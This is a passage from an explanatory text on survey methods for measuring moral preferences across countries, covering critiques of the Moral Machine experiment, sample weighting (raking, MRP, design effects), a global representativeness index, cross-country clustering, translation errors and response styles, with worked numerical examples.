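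Bigman and Gray's main study used samples from the United States (1,174 people) and the United Kingdom (1,178). The online platform Prolific recruited them to match each country on age, sex and ethnicity. The match was close, although older people were somewhat under-represented. Bigman and Gray asked how self-driving cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each factor except humans versus pets. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a version with two answers, such as killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The other 1,223 had a third option, to treat both groups equally.

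Answers to the two-option version closely matched the Moral Machine's results. For example, 87.7% of people chose to save women rather than men. When equal treatment of men and women was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives.

This experiment helps separate the effect of the sample from the effect of the question. Bigman and Gray recruited people differently from the Moral Machine but found much the same preferences when they forced a choice. When they recruited the same way but added one option, most of those preferences disappeared. In these two countries, the question seems to have mattered more than the sample. The evidence is limited because Prolific's members are also online volunteers and both countries are rich and Western.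 Bigman and Gray accept that preferences may vary across cultures, but they argue that the Moral Machine would be insensitive to a preference for equality anywhere.

Two more studies used American online workers. In one, 843 people could choose to have cars ignore personal features when deciding whom to kill. Most chose this for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted cars to favour people who obey the law. In the other, 993 people chose between a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and one that also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. Of these people, 89.9% chose the first car.

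### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can affect the result, but objected to Bigman and Gray's original wording. The two unequal options mentioned killing. The equal option did not, though it could have said, just as accurately, "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Awad and colleagues also noted that Bigman and Gray's later, more neutral wording reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

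The wording probably mattered, but it may not account for the whole drop, because the later study also used a different platform and had no British respondents. The wording also cannot explain away the main finding, because large majorities still wanted cars to ignore sex, fitness and status.

The team also argued that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. If millions had done so, the age effect would have been close to zero. Bigman and Gray's figure of about 80% provides a test of this. If 80% of visitors had ignored age, and so spared the young half the time, while the other 20% had always spared the young, the young would have survived in 60% of dilemmas and the elderly in 40%. That is an effect of 0.20, compared with the actual effect of 0.49.

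Either the Moral Machine's visitors cared more about age than Bigman and Gray's respondents did, or many people who want cars to ignore age still use it when they have to choose. The second explanation is more likely, because Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to versions with or without a third option, and those without it mostly favoured the young. The game also made age hard to ignore. Both groups in an age dilemma had the same number of members, so a visitor who disregarded age could base a choice only on the car's path, the traffic lights and the position of the passengers.

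The reply's best evidence comes from unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still favoured humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. On sex, fitness, inaction and pedestrians versus passengers, the most common position was equal treatment. The sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas only on status, where visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues concede that this shows the value of letting people state a preference for equal treatment, and suggest that the dilemmas may have exposed a bias that people would not want cars to act on.

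However, each slider started roughly where the visitor's earlier choices had implied, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. To reduce this problem, the team repeated the analysis with only the sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. The volunteers were still the same self-selected group.

On most factors, the two teams' findings are closer than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want to save more lives and, when given the option, usually choose to treat people equally regardless of sex, fitness or status. The teams still disagree about age, since respondents in the slider data favoured the young, while Bigman and Gray's respondents favoured equal treatment.

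### A choice that becomes a policy

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques sees a more basic problem than the missing option. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, she argues that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", because a car's software applies the same rule in every similar case. Jaques thinks the Moral Machine should ask participants what the world would be like if every car followed the rule, instead of what should happen in one crash.

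Many people would save a baby in a stroller rather than an elderly person. Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where every car follows that rule. Children run around safely while cars swerve away from them and into the elderly, who soon can't go shopping. A policy of hitting whoever is crossing illegally amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking, though it may seem fair in a single case. And if cars swerved onto the pavement to avoid anyone in the street, people would be safer walking in the street than on the pavement.

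People thinking about policy can also consider solutions that a choice between two crashes leaves out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines. Where a hard choice remains, Jaques suggests that a partly random rule might be fairest.

The car park example is exaggerated. A working car would normally brake, and a rule that applied only when the brakes had failed and someone had to die would rarely affect shoppers. But the general point still holds, because a small shift in risk can affect many people when every car makes the same shift.

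In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) describe a version of this problem themselves. A car that leaves more room for a truck may leave less for a cyclist, and over millions of miles such decisions determine who dies. Suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both save 80 lives but divide the remaining 20 deaths differently. Awad and colleagues say that the Moral Machine's data do not solve this problem but are a useful starting point for research on it. They also defend simple dilemmas as a way to isolate the principles behind people's intuitions, and think that experts should make the final rules, not voters in a referendum.

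That defence works if the aim is to study moral intuitions, but less well if the aim is to program a car, because a person can sincerely prefer one outcome in a single crash and still reject a rule that would produce it every time.

### What better sampling could repair

In an earlier manuscript of their article, Awad and colleagues hoped that the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. A consultation with a carefully drawn sample in each country could correct many of the problems with the Moral Machine's sample. Interviewers could reach people who are offline, and random selection would stop technology enthusiasts from dominating the results. Researchers could also learn whether the three clusters reflect the views of whole populations or only those of the kind of people who volunteer for an online experiment about cars.

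Such a sample would not need millions of people. If 1,000 people in a country each answered 13 dilemmas, they would give 2,000 answers about age, enough to estimate its effect to within about four or five percentage points. Covering 130 countries would take 130,000 people, less than 6% of the number who played. Studying particular combinations of factors would require a larger sample, but for the main effects the difficulty is finding and interviewing the right people.

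Even a perfect sample would not fix the flaws in the questions. People who had to choose between a man and a woman still could not say that sex should not matter, and people judging a single crash still would not see the effects of a rule. Researchers would have to change the questions, for example by giving a random half of the sample an option for equal treatment, or by showing people how many passengers, cyclists and pedestrians would die each year under different rules. This need not be expensive, since Bigman and Gray used only 2,352 people to show how much a third option mattered.

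## How do weights correct a sample, and what do they cost?

UNDP interviewed about as many people in the Comoros as in India, so a researcher who wants a combined average for the two countries has to weight the answers first. Weights correct imbalances between groups she can identify and count, but they usually make the result less precise.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification, which the Moral Machine team used on its American visitors, weights the respondents in each cell by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Narrower cells, such as women under 30 who live in cities, make it more plausible that respondents resemble the other people in their cell, but they also leave more cells with no respondents. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education and a split between city and countryside give 120 cells per country, or 12,000 for 100 countries.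 With a panel of 1,000 people, more than nine tenths of those 12,000 cells would be empty. The researcher also needs to know how many people each cell contains, and a census office may publish figures for age and for education but not for each combination of the two.

### Raking

Raking needs only the population total for each trait. Suppose half of a country's adults are women and half of all adults finished school. A sample of 200 contains 80 women and 120 men, and 140 of the 200 finished school.

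The researcher multiplies the women's answers by 1.25 and the men's by 0.83, so that each sex counts as 100 people. People who finished school still count as 142 instead of 100, so she multiplies their answers by 0.71 and everyone else's by 1.71. That corrects schooling, but the women now count as 96 instead of 100. She adjusts for sex again, then for schooling, and after a few rounds both totals are right.

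| | In the sample | After raking | In the country, per 200 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who finished school | 60 | 55 | 30 |
| Women who did not | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Men who finished school | 80 | 45 | 70 |
| Men who did not | 40 | 55 | 30 |

In this country, most girls leave school early and most boys don't. Raking matches the sample to the totals for sex and for schooling, but it gets all four combinations wrong because the totals contain no information about how sex and schooling are related. If women who left school early answer a question differently from other people, the raked result will give their view too little weight.

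Researchers also use raking to check a sample. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors Americans use for AI, recruited 12,933 people through Prolific in monthly samples of about 1,000 and checked each sample with the raking procedure of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Gender, ethnicity, education and age were within half a percentage point of the national figures every month, so weighting on these traits would change very little. But people who do online tasks for money may be more familiar with AI than others of the same age and education, and this check could not detect that.

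### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Cells with very few people produce erratic estimates. If a panel includes four older village women from a small country and all four approve of an act, post-stratification puts approval among all such women at 100%. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, makes these estimates less extreme.

The researcher fits a statistical model that predicts answers from traits such as age, sex, schooling and country. For each cell, the model combines the average answer of the cell's own members with a prediction based on similar people elsewhere. In a simplified version, a cell with *n* respondents gets this estimate:

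*n*/(*n* + *k*) × the cell's own average + *k*/(*n* + *k*) × the prediction

Here *k* is the variance of answers within cells divided by the variance of the cells' true averages around the model's predictions. Suppose that *k* is 16 and the model predicts 60% approval for older village women. Because all four women sampled approve, the estimate is 4/20 × 100% + 16/20 × 60%, or 68%. If there were 64 women and all approved, the estimate would be 92%.

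The researcher then multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results, as in ordinary post-stratification.

MRP can even estimate an empty cell, which gets the prediction of 60%. This is useful for a global panel, where most narrow cells are empty, but it is especially risky for moral questions. If a small people holds a view that similar groups do not share, the model moves the estimate for that people towards the other groups' views, and moves it furthest when the panel has the fewest members of that people.

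### The price in precision

Unequal weights make a result depend heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss of precision with the *design effect*:

design effect = *n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)²

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *w* is each respondent's weight. The design effect is 1 when all the weights are equal and rises as they become more unequal. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted, randomly chosen people who would give the same precision.

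Suppose three countries hold 70%, 25% and 5% of a combined population, and a researcher interviews 400 people in each. Each country supplies a third of the sample, so the weights per person are 2.1, 0.75 and 0.15. Across all 1,200 people, the weights add up to 1,200 and their squares add up to 1,998. The design effect is 1,200 × 1,998 / 1,200², or about 1.67, and the effective sample size is about 721.

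A researcher could avoid the loss from weighting by interviewing people in proportion to population, but she would then learn little about the smallest country. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests a compromise at the planning stage, allocating interviews in proportion to the square root of each group's population.

| Interviews in the three countries | Effective sample overall | Margin of error overall | Margin of error in the smallest country |
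|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 400, 400, 400 | 721 | ±3.7 points | ±4.9 points |
| Proportional: 840, 300, 60 | 1,200 | ±2.8 points | ±12.7 points |
| Square root: 643, 385, 172 | 1,065 | ±3.0 points | ±7.5 points |

The square-root design keeps almost all the overall precision and reduces the error for the smallest country by about two fifths. All three designs use weights that count every person equally, which is an ethical choice as well as a statistical one.

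Kish's formula is a rule of thumb because it uses only the weights, not the answers. Suppose 90% of people approve in the large country, 50% in the middle one and 10% in the small one. The equal design would then be about as precise as a random sample of 1,200 people, rather than the 721 given by the formula. This is partly because opinion in the large country is nearly unanimous, and partly because fixing the number of interviews in each country stops the mix of countries from varying by chance. The formula can also overstate precision, since it doesn't account for the precision lost by interviewing clusters of people who think alike.

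### Measuring the imbalance

Hadfield's Global Representativeness Index measures how far a sample's make-up is from the population's. For each group, it takes the difference between the group's share of the sample, *p*, and its share of the population, *q*, and ignores the sign. Half the sum of these differences is called the total variation distance, and the index is one minus that distance:

index = 1 − ½ Σ|*p* − *q*|

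A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. In the equal three-country sample, the differences are about 36.7, 8.3 and 28.3 percentage points. Half their sum is 36.7 points, so the index is about 0.63. To reach 1, the researcher would have to move 440 of her 1,200 interviews to the large country.

The index gives the same score to a panel with too many people from a group as to one with too few by the same margin, but weighting reduces the effective sample much more when there are too few. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population, and one panel of 1,000 includes 10 of its members while another includes 190. Both panels are off by nine percentage points, so both score 0.91. Weighting the first panel multiplies each minority member's answer by 10 and reduces the effective sample to 550. Weighting the second reduces the effective sample only to 950.

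### How Global Dialogues is sampled

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, publishes the index and runs Global Dialogues, a series of surveys on AI with about 1,000 people in each round. Prolific recruits the participants and describes its recruitment in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025).

Prolific divides the world into regions and gives each a share of the places equal to its share of the world's population. If Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it gets 8.5% of the places. Where Prolific has many members, it also controls the numbers by sex and country. Where members are scarce, people from any country in the region can join until the places are filled. Staff monitor enrollment, reopen the study to groups with too few participants and sometimes message members directly. Participants spend about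 30 minutes on a platform run by the company Remesh, where they write answers and vote on other people's in one of seven languages.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls this quota sample of online volunteers "a representative sample of the globe", but it is much more representative for some traits than for others. On average, it scores 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. The country score is probably lower because participants from one country can fill places meant for a whole region.

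For country, gender and age combined, the average is 0.34. That combination has 2,699 cells, so even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score no more than about 0.79. Global Dialogues reaches 43% of that maximum.

### How it compares with other surveys

The Collective Intelligence Project calculates the index for 13 traits or combinations of traits and averages them into an overall score. It has published results for several large surveys, including Afrobarometer, which interviews people in 39 African countries.

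| | Global Dialogues | World Values Survey | Pew, spring 2024 | Afrobarometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per round | about 1,000 | about 58,000 | 41,483 | 53,444 |
| Comparison population | World | World | Its 35 countries | Its 39 countries |
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Country | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Religion | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
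| Urban or rural home | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Age | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The scores for Pew and Afrobarometer are not comparable with the other two, because the project measures each of these surveys only against the countries that survey covers. Measured against the whole world, Afrobarometer would score about 0.35.

Global Dialogues scores higher overall than the World Values Survey mainly because it recruits from more countries, about 59 per round compared with the World Values Survey's average of about 40. This helps it on the nine of 13 scores that involve geography. On the other four (religion, gender, age, and urban or rural home), the World Values Survey averages 0.85 and Global Dialogues 0.79, so using only those four would have reversed the ranking.

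The people who made that choice had a stake in the result. The Collective Intelligence Project runs one of the surveys in the comparison. Hadfield and Konya (2025) wrote the index's software, and one works for the project and the other for Remesh. The project has published the code and the population data, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but its conclusion that "deliberate design beats raw sample size" depends on what it decided to average. The verbal labels also vary between sources, with an overall score of 0.64 counted as "good" in Hadfield's paper and as "moderate" in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Python Library*.

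The World Values Survey is much more precise than Global Dialogues. For country, gender and age combined, Hadfield reports average effective samples of 189 for Global Dialogues and 5,695 for the World Values Survey, which correspond to margins of error of about seven percentage points and just over one.

### Cells with nobody in them

The figure of 189 does not fit Hadfield's statement that Global Dialogues retains about 34% of its precision after weighting. The average round has 1,075 people, and 34% of that is about 365.

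The 34% and the effective sample of 189 come from different calculations. Hadfield drops every cell with no respondents, rescales the population shares of the remaining cells so they add up to one, and calculates the design effect from the rescaled shares. The 34% is one divided by this design effect. To get the effective sample, Hadfield also multiplies the number of respondents by the share who belong to a cell in the population data. A result of 189 implies that this share is about 53%.

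The share is surprisingly low, because respondents drop out of this count only if the population data have no cell for their combination of country, gender and age, which should be rare. Hadfield does not explain the loss. If it comes from differences in how the two datasets label people, the real effective sample is closer to 350, roughly what the simpler formula in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* gives. The score of 0.34 would then also be too low, because the index counts unmatched respondents as misplaced. The World Values Survey has a similar gap, since 43% of its average sample would be about 25,000 people, not 5,695, but it is much more precise by either calculation.

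Dropping empty cells can also make a bad sample look good. Suppose the researcher with three countries interviews 600 people in the middle country, 600 in the small one and nobody in the large one. Her effective sample size rises from 721 to 831, although she has missed 70% of the population. The index falls from 0.63 to 0.30, so it is worth reporting both the index and the effective sample size, as Hadfield recommends.

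She should also say that her result describes only two countries. *When Is There Enough Data to Create a Global Statistic*, a World Bank paper by Mahler, Serajuddin and Maeda, suggests not publishing a global figure if the data cover less than half of the world's population. That rule would catch a missing large country, but not a group that is missing from the data in every country.

### Errors that weights leave in place

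The Global Representativeness Index uses only country, gender, age, religion and urban or rural home, so a panel made up entirely of university graduates could score a perfect 1. Hadfield acknowledges that a high-scoring sample can still give biased results if the people within each cell are not typical of it.

Suppose 40% of the people in a cell are online and 50% of them approve of an act, while 20% of those offline approve. The true figure for the cell is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20%, or 32%, but an online panel will estimate 50%. Giving the cell a larger weight makes that wrong figure count for more in the total. Raking and MRP have the same problem because they use the same answers.

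The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for such errors in 2018. Bradley and colleagues, with Meng among them, used it in their study of American vaccination surveys:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

*N* is the population size, *n* is the sample size, and *σ* is the standard deviation of answers in the population. The remaining term, *ρ*, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that answer is in the sample.

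If the cell contains a million adults and the panel has 1,000 of them, the square root is about 31.6 and *σ* is about 0.47. An error of 18 points then requires a correlation of only 0.012. With that correlation, the estimate from the 1,000 respondents is no more accurate than one from a random sample of about seven people.

Interviewing everyone who is online would not reduce the error. With 400,000 respondents, the square root falls to about 1.2, but the correlation rises to about 0.32, so the error is still 18 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* points out that a researcher cannot calculate the correlation from her own data, because she has no answers from the people she missed.

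Bradley and colleagues compared vaccination estimates from three weighted online American surveys with official counts. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. Its weights did not include education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults, which helps to explain the error.

The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey weighted its sample by education and ethnicity as well as by age and sex. Only 14% of its respondents had no more than a high-school education, and weighting raised their share to the correct 39%. Even after this weighting, the survey overestimated vaccination by 14 points in mid-May 2021.

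The surveys' design effects did not indicate their errors. The Facebook survey was less accurate than the Household Pulse, but its design effect was only 1.4 to 1.5, compared with 4.4 to 4.8. By Kish's formula, its 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to a random sample of more than 160,000 people. When Bradley and colleagues included the bias, the equivalent sample in April 2021 was fewer than 10 people. The smaller and more accurate Axios-Ipsos survey recruited people from random addresses and gave internet access to those who had none. It needed little weighting, and its design effect was 1.1 to 1.2.

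*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's researchers, argues that Meng's framework does not separate sampling bias from other errors. For example, some people may have falsely said they were vaccinated, and better sampling would not have changed their answers. This objection is sound, and it also applies to moral questions, where people may give the respectable answer. The paper also argues that a survey with a poor estimate of the level can still be useful for tracking trends. This does not hold for the survey's vaccination figures, because their error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the trend was wrong as well.

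Weights still help in most cases. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared German surveys from 2021 and 2022 with official vaccination records. Weights made the estimates for adults under 60 more accurate in 18 of 23 surveys, and those for people aged 60 and over in 30 of 39. But the average error fell only from 11 points to 9 in the younger group and from 7 to 6 in the older one.

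The best case for volunteer samples comes from the Global Mind Project, which recruits people through Facebook and Google ads and adjusts its ad spending to fill quotas for age, sex and region. *Global Mind Project data in the United States* (Taylor, Sukhoi and colleagues, 2025) compared 114,721 responses with official statistics and a Pew survey. After weighting by age and sex, most results were within five to seven points of the benchmarks. The share of people in mental health treatment was within one point in three of four years, although errors of five to eight points in particular age groups partly cancelled out.

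The largest difference was in the share of people who said they had two or fewer close friends, which was 15 points higher than in Pew's survey. People who click on an offer of a free "mental wellbeing score" may be lonelier than others of the same age and sex. The question's wording also differed, so the sample may not explain the whole gap. Taylor and colleagues work for Sapien Labs, which runs the project. They tested it only in the United States, where by their figures 93% of people use the internet.

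Only 7% of people there are offline, which largely explains why an online quota sample can work there and fail elsewhere. If approval of an act is 30 percentage points higher among people online than among people offline, leaving out the offline group produces an error of about 2 points there, compared with 18 points in the cell where 60% of people are offline.

The only reliable remedy is to interview some of the missing people. Suppose the researcher replaces 100 of her 1,000 online respondents with 100 randomly chosen people who are offline, then weights the online group to 40% and the offline group to 60%. Her design effect rises to about 3.8 and her effective sample falls to 265, but on average her estimate now matches the true 32%, with a margin of error of about five points.

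## How many cultures must a panel cover, and do they hear the same question?

Interviewing people who are offline improves the sample within a country, but the organiser of a global panel also has to choose which countries to include. The number needed depends on how much moral judgment varies between countries.

### How much moral judgment varies

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured how far people favour those close to them over strangers. Gallup's interviewers questioned 63,788 people in 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Each respondent imagined splitting $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. In a last question, the two people were a compatriot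 and someone from anywhere in the world.

On average, the more distant person received about 26% of the money in China, India and Israel and 46% in Ethiopia. Differences within countries were larger. Worldwide, 26% of respondents split the money equally every time, while 17% gave the more distant person a fifth or less. In the working-paper version of *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden 2022), a respondent's country explains only 8.4% of the variation. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the standard deviation is about 4 points across country averages and about 13 points across people within a typical country.

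Some of the variation within countries is noise, since few people answer such questions with perfect consistency. If half of all the variation were noise, countries would account for about 17% of the rest.

The team asked a random half of the respondents to do what they thought morally right and gave the other half no such instruction. Both halves divided the money almost the same way, so people who favoured their own group seem to have thought it right to do so.

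*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used three dilemmas in which one death saves five lives. In the first, a man diverts a runaway railway wagon onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, and the one person's body stops the wagon. In the third, the man pushes a large person off a footbridge into the wagon's path. About 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website responded. Averaged across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the first case, 72% in the second and 51% in the third.

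Support for sacrificing one person to save others followed the same order across the dilemmas in all 42 countries, but the level of support differed. Earlier studies often compared the United States with China or Japan. This exaggerated the gap between East and West because Americans are among the Western respondents most willing to sacrifice one person, and Chinese and Japanese respondents are among the least willing in Asia.

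As in the site's main experiment, the participants were volunteers and skewed towards young men. None of the 42 countries is in Africa. Awad and colleagues also found less support for sacrifice in countries where people have few chances to replace their friends and partners, perhaps because endorsing a sacrifice makes a person seem less trustworthy. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua, which does not fit this explanation easily, since small-scale societies tend to be close-knit.

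In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied people online surveys seldom reach. They presented short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and in two Western ones, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. In the stories, someone hit a person, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied whether the act was deliberate or accidental, or whether the person who did it had a motive.

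Overall, intent made the odds of a judgment one step harsher, on a five-point scale, five times as high. It mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the Yasawa islanders of Fiji. Yet people in all ten societies excused hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire, and none excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed it would toughen that person up.

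*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* also found that people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies generally condemned a wrong less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority approved of it.

People in different societies thus seem to recognise many of the same considerations but give them different weight. A panel from a few countries might correctly find that people judge pushing someone to be worse than pulling a switch, yet greatly misjudge how many people would accept either.

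### A country is a poor stand-in for a culture

Survey organisers usually count countries because censuses and polling companies are national. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues warn against equating countries with cultures. They cite a study in India in which Brahmins thought it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. A national average would combine the Brahmins' answers with those of Indians who attach no importance to the rule.

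Moral views also differ by politics within countries. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* notes that progressives put most weight on care and equality, while conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. The Moral Machine's three clusters group whole countries, so they don't show these differences.

The effect of education also differs from place to place. Cappelen and colleagues found that well-educated city dwellers in Western Europe, the United States and Australia treated strangers more equally than their compatriots did, while those in the rest of the sample treated strangers less equally. Online panels tend to include too many such people everywhere. On this question, they would overstate impartiality in the West and understate it elsewhere, which could produce a gap that doesn't exist.

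If a panel had 20 people from each of 50 countries, a minority that makes up a tenth of its country would have two members on average, and many smaller peoples would have none. To cover cultures, an organiser would have to reserve places for language groups, religions or regions within countries. Interviewers for the universalism survey recorded each respondent's language and usually their state or province, covering 1,341 regions. Researchers can use such records to check whether groups within a country differ more than neighbouring countries do.

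### What 1,000 people in ten countries are worth

As with neighbours in a door-to-door survey, each extra person from the same country adds less information than someone from a new one. Suppose a panel has *k* countries with *m* people in each. Let *ρ* be the share of the variance in answers that lies between countries, and *σ*² the total variance. The variance of the panel's average is then:

*σ*² × (*ρ*/*k* + (1 − *ρ*)/(*km*))

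The first term comes from which countries are in the panel, and only adding countries reduces it. The second comes from which people are in the panel. A simple random sample of the same size would have a variance of *σ*²/(*km*). Dividing one by the other gives the design effect from clustering:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The money questions suggest a *ρ* of about 0.1. With 100 people in each of ten countries, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 1,000 people give about as much precision as 92 independent ones. Spread evenly over 50 countries, they would give about as much as 345.

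| Panel | Effective sample, *ρ* = 0.1 | Margin of error, *ρ* = 0.1 | Effective sample, *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people in 10 countries | 92 | ±10.2 points | 33 |
| 10,000 people in 10 countries | 99 | ±9.8 points | 33 |
| 1,000 people in 25 countries | 204 | ±6.9 points | 79 |
| 1,000 people in 50 countries | 345 | ±5.3 points | 149 |
| 1,000 people in 100 countries | 526 | ±4.3 points | 270 |

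The margins assume a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split. The last column matters because *ρ* depends on the question and on the societies in the study. In Barrett and colleagues' statistical model, society accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in answers to a given story, but they chose societies that differed greatly.

A panel of *k* countries has an effective sample of at most *k*/*ρ*, however many people it interviews. With ten countries and a *ρ* of 0.1, the limit is 100 independent people, which is why ten times as many interviews barely change the result. At that *ρ*, a margin of error of three points would require at least 107 countries, or about 70 after correcting for the fact that only about 195 exist.

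With *ρ* at 0.1, Global Dialogues and the World Values Survey each have an effective sample of just under 400, although the World Values Survey has more than 50 times as many respondents. The World Values Survey still describes each of its countries far more precisely.

All these figures apply to panels whose countries are drawn at random, with equal numbers of people from each. Hardly any panel meets those conditions. Organisers choose countries where they have partners, a translation or enough members on a platform, and the formula does not measure any bias that results. India and China are so populous that a sensible design would include both and draw the other countries at random.

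The formula doesn't apply if the researcher wants to describe only the countries in her panel, because she isn't generalising to others. It also matters less when the panel leaves out few people. The 60 countries in the universalism survey have 85% of the world's population. If people elsewhere gave strangers 10 points more on average, the survey's figure for the world would be only 1.5 points too low.

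More countries also cost more money. If adding a country costs *C* and each interview costs *c*, the most precise panel for a given budget has this many people per country:

*m* = √(*C*/*c* × (1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

With *ρ* at 0.1, a door-to-door survey that costs $20,000 per country and $20 per interview should sample about 95 people per country. An online panel that costs $500 per country and $5 per answer should sample only 30. Surveying 100 people in each of ten countries may therefore be a reasonable use of a door-to-door budget, even though the result is imprecise, but it is harder to defend for an online panel.

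### When people hear a different question

These calculations assume that everyone answers the same question. Survey organisers usually check a translation by having a second translator put it back into the original language. Cappelen and colleagues did this for 70 languages and Awad and colleagues for the trolley dilemmas. This check catches plain mistakes but can miss a change of meaning. If a French translator rendered "stranger" as *étranger*, the second translator might turn it back into "stranger", but many respondents would understand "foreigner".

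Even a good translation can confuse people. In 11% of the decisions in the universalism survey, respondents gave more to the distant person than to the close one. Some may have meant to, so the team compared these answers with whether respondents said they had helped a stranger in the past month. Among respondents who gave the distant person half or less, those who gave more were more likely to have helped, but among those who gave more than half, those who gave more were less likely to have helped. Apparently, many in the second group had mixed up the two recipients, or the interviewer had recorded the answer the wrong way round.

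The team reversed the answers of 4,328 people, or 6.8% of the sample. The most common pattern among them was to give everything to the more distant recipient each time. The correction changed the worldwide average by at most about seven points. It hardly affected most of the findings, partly because the problem was about equally common in rich and poor countries. But some of the evidence that living under democracy makes people more impartial was no longer statistically significant when the team used the original answers.

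It is harder to notice when people understand the words but consider a different issue. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They understand the role of intentions perfectly well, including in cases of incest, yet they expect catastrophe even if the couple did not know that they were related. Astuti and Bloch argue that people are thinking about both who is to blame and what incest would mean for society. A single rating of how bad the act is would mix the two.

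Barrett and colleagues note that some Pacific societies have norms against speculating about other people's reasons, so the Yasawa islanders in Fiji may have cared about intentions more than they were willing to say. They did accept self-defence as an excuse. Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* objects that people everywhere could take intentions into account but show it in different ways.

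### Agreeing with everything

People also have habits in how they answer questions, which survey researchers call *response styles*. Some tend to agree with any statement, some choose the ends of a scale and some stay near the middle. If a habit is more common in one country than another, the resulting difference in answers can look like a moral difference.

Suppose 20% of the people in a country agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and 40% of the others think a doctor may hide a fatal diagnosis. If the statement is "A doctor may hide a fatal diagnosis", 20% + 0.8 × 40%, or 52%, will agree. The researcher can read the opposite statement to a random half of the sample, and 20% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%, of that half will agree. The two figures add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the share of people who agree with everything. Excluding those people gives (52 − 20)/80, or 40%, which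 is the share of the others who think a doctor may hide the diagnosis.

The method corrects only for people who agree automatically. People who choose extreme numbers need a different remedy, such as choosing between two concrete acts instead of giving a rating. But a forced choice can hide a preference for equal treatment, as it did in the Moral Machine.

### Three levels of measurement invariance

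If a questionnaire has several questions about each value, researchers can test whether it measures the same thing in every culture. A well-known example is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ. Its first version measured five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One of its purity questions asks whether people agree that "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

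Statisticians model each answer as the sum of a starting level, a slope multiplied by the person's concern for purity, and noise. For example, people in three countries might answer on a five-point scale.

| | Starting level | Slope | Answer at a concern of 2 | Answer at a concern of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Country C | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

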